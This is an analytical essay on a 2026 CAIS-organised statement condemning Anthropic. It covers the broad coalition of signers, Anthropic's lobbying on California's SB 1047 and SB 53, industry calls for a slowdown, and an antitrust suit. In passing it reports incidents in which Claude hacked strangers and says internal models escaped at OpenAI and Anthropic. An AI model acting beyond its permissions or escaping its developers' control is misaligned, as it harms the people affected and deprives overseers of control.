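The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, though its own accounts differ in emphasis. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said CAIS had "joined" a coalition, as if it were one signer among many. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in CAIS's newsletter, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that CAIS had led the effort. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS. CAIS's role as organiser makes it harder to treat the signers' agreement as independent.

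The website lists about 90 names. Those from the AI safety movement include Soares, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. The list also includes the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, several Fields medallists and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, signed too. Supporters of e/acc want AI developed as fast as possible. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and CAIS reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

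According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of dropping in February 2026 its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the commitments to pause is accurate, but "quietly" is harder to defend. News coverage at the time, which the AI Now Institute reproduces in part, quoted the institute's Heidy Khlaaf calling the change a "strategic announcement" meant to show that Anthropic was open for business. The argument for the change was that a company that paused alone would fall behind without reducing the overall risk much. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* replied that weaker commitments make everyone move faster, which becomes a reason to weaken them again.

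The statement did not stop Anthropic from going public. On 19 November the company raised more than $81 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market flotation, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its value reached about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day, but Nolan reported nine days later that it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Share prices move for many reasons, so these changes don't measure the statement's influence. Any effect on recruits or legislators would take longer to appear.

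### A coalition against one company

Hendrycks said the signers "disagree on almost everything", and some of them would have struggled to share any other platform. Émile Torres is a prominent critic of the philosophies that produced much of the AI safety movement. Tim Estes chairs Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that warned Kansas voters about Bernie Sanders regulating AI. John Sherman signed even though the organisation leading the statement had dismissed him in 2025. Party, views on a pause and past remarks did not matter as long as a person was willing to condemn Anthropic.

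The wording made this possible because people with opposite aims could read it in different ways.

| Complaint about Anthropic | What a supporter of a halt could mean | What a supporter of faster or more open AI could mean |
|---|---|---|
| It is racing to build self-improving AI | Nobody should build it | No single company should control it |
| It weakened its safety promises | It should have kept its promise to pause | It never believed its own warnings |
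| It lobbied for self-serving regulation | The rules it proposed were too weak | The rules it proposed would hurt smaller competitors |

People had already made both versions of the complaint about regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. In October 2026, by contrast, safety advocates attacked a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, because it would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. The signers could agree that Anthropic's lobbying was selfish even if they disagreed about whether AI companies needed more regulation or less.

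The coalition is therefore a conflationary alliance, and an unusually easy one to maintain, because its members have to share only an objection. They could not write a bill together, since Soares wants to halt the technology that Verdon wants to accelerate. Even the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which some of the signers would reject.

There are good reasons to be stricter with Anthropic than with companies that promise less. If a company known for safety says it can manage the danger, a legislator may assume the danger is under control. The statement is also mostly about honesty, since it accuses Anthropic of acting against its own warnings. Someone who thinks those warnings are exaggerated can still object to the company acting against them.

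But singling out Anthropic could teach companies not to promise to pause, since a company that never made the promise escapes this criticism. Defenders of the statement can reply that a promise is worthless if nobody complains when a company drops it. Both points are fair, and campaigners could reduce the problem by also criticising companies that never made the promise.

A statement against only one company might also help its competitors. Igor Babuschkin, one of the signers, co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023. These links don't show that either man acted for a competitor, and Babuschkin now runs a different company. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic is the best of the available companies, researchers who avoid it for another developer could make matters worse.

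Anthropic was already isolated within the industry. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that it was the only leading developer that refused to sign an open letter to Washington led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Its isolation made it easier to assemble a coalition against Anthropic, but its refusal also suggests that it was more willing than its competitors to break with the industry, which campaigners sometimes need a company to do.

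### Anthropic's defence and doubts within the movement

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* had reported a similar defence after Coxon's resignation, in which a spokesperson mentioned the company's tests for dangerous abilities and its openness about risk. The response that Nolan published ten days after CAIS made its three charges did not directly address any of them.

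Amodei had given a much fuller answer in October to Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind California's 2025 safety law. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. They included deals for $500 billion in computing power, the weaker commitments, the leaked bill, and Anthropic's claim in a letter to Congress that a configuration error best explained incidents in which its model Claude hacked strangers. Anthropic later partly withdrew the letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better, but defended the changed commitments as necessary for flexibility.

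He answered with his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of its Mythos model, a dispute with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. The costs are evidence that Anthropic's concern for safety is more than branding, but they don't address Soares's objection that someone who believes what Amodei believes should be doing much more.

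Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings are sincere. He points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the danger for marketing. But it does not settle whether Anthropic unfairly uses its reputation for fearing AI, since leaders can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit from being known for it.

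The forum post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* raises the concern that activists encourage enmity because stories about enemies attract attention. Its example is Yudkowsky telling Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The post expresses doubt that this is true and notes that hardly anyone in the movement criticised Yudkowsky for saying it. The post appeared before the statement, but its concern could also apply to the statement, whose title puns on "misanthropic".

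Many prominent AI safety organisations do not appear on the website's list. None of the listed signers gives METR, Redwood Research or Coefficient Giving as an affiliation. Hendrycks has reported that some groups agreed privately but feared for their relationships or funding. As an organiser of the statement, he had a reason to suggest that its support was wider than the list. His claim is still plausible, because some people in the movement had long suspected that groups could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic but risked their grants if they called the company harmful.

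The claim is hard to check, because a group that stayed silent for fear of losing money would be unlikely to say so. Some groups may simply have disagreed with the statement, and others may have avoided it because their research requires neutrality. The list of signers doesn't show why a group didn't sign, but an anonymous survey of staff could.

### Why one California bill failed and the next became law

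Two California bills, both written by Scott Wiener, offer the best comparison between a safety bill that most leading companies opposed and one that a leading company endorsed. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored the first, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as the governor signed it |
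|---|---|---|
| Main duty of developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million per violation |
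| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and asked to count compliance with federal or European rules |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

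Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047 before it supported the bill. The original text would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue developers for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to remove both provisions. The following month he dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's lawsuits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. CAIS is therefore right that Anthropic lobbied to weaken a safety bill, but Anthropic also gave the weaker version some support, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

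Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite that support and Elon Musk's. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. These objections cannot fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power and places its main duties on the biggest companies.

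SB 53's lighter requirements better explain why companies fought it much less than SB 1047. By the final vote, Wiener had also removed a plan for outside audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, several days before the legislature finished voting and three weeks before Newsom signed it. Industry associations still objected, but there was no campaign like the one against SB 1047. The endorsement probably helped most by giving Newsom an answer to anyone who said the law would drive AI companies out of California.

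Newsom had other reasons to sign SB 53. It followed the advice of his own experts, and the defeat of the federal moratorium had made a new state law less likely to become unenforceable immediately. With only two bills and so many differences between them, nobody can calculate how much Anthropic's support contributed. That support was partly a result of the weaker requirements, so the two are not separate causes.

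Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor". If so, the companies that did not endorse the law may have influenced its contents more than Anthropic, which did. Legislators often weaken a bill to satisfy its strongest opponents, and a company that supports the bill can do little about that unless it is willing to spend money and call in political favours to get a stronger text.

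### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, which was much more capable than its previous models.

PauseAI quickly made use of the call. In *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked what people learn about AI when the company with the most powerful model fears losing control. The headline slightly overstated the call, since Anthropic had asked for the option to pause rather than for a pause. Five months later Fournes signed the statement against Anthropic. He could use the company's warning as evidence without treating the company as an ally.

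In early September, OpenAI published its own series of worried posts, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks AI companies are flawed messengers because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing or shifting the blame. Coxon resigned days after the posts. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of leading companies then called for a slowdown. Amodei contributed an essay on pacing the frontier.

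A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. But competition law restricts what companies can agree among themselves. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

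Campaigners who distrust the companies might welcome the lawsuit, but it could make a slowdown harder to arrange. Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to supply less. Most campaigners want governments to force the companies to slow down together, which would remove the legal problem. But if governments do not act, a voluntary agreement may be the only way to get a slowdown.

On 29 September the White House offered the companies a set of voluntary commitments called the Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX took part. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These steps do not require any company to slow down, and there is no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment.

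After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin listed this among his criticisms because it is hard to reconcile with a call for everyone to slow down. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. But the remark is consistent with his "race to the top", which has always depended on staying near the front.

### Separating pressure from access

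The timing suggests that campaigners deserve some credit for the accord. The White House showed little interest in stronger oversight in May, when Trump decided not to sign an executive order on AI, but it announced the accord within a month of Coxon's resignation, the surge in public attention and the calls from company leaders. However, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in August that internal models had escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such incidents may have led officials to act regardless of any campaign.

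Coxon's warning also shows how hard it is to separate pressure from access. People listened to him because he had worked inside two leading companies, but he created pressure only by leaving. Pressure and access were also both involved in California, where outside groups wrote and promoted SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement made it easier to sign. The bill would not have existed without those groups, but it might have become law even if Anthropic had not endorsed it, since Newsom's own experts favoured transparency.

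Insiders' influence is particularly hard to measure because much of it happens in private. A researcher may persuade a company to delay a model and never tell anyone, or may stay for years and wrongly believe they achieved something. Campaigners' efforts are easier to see, so people may overrate them. A company can also announce a safety measure it had already planned and let campaigners or its own staff take the credit.

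Anthropic's draft federal bill is a rare case in which outsiders saw what access had produced. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, as saying that Anthropic had turned its published proposals into legal language and shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The draft did not include everything the company wanted, and Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether its newer ideas about pacing could become law. Mowshowitz replied that a draft sent to Congress shows legislators what a company will accept, so a weak one makes a strong law less likely. Safety advocates could object only because someone leaked the text to the press.
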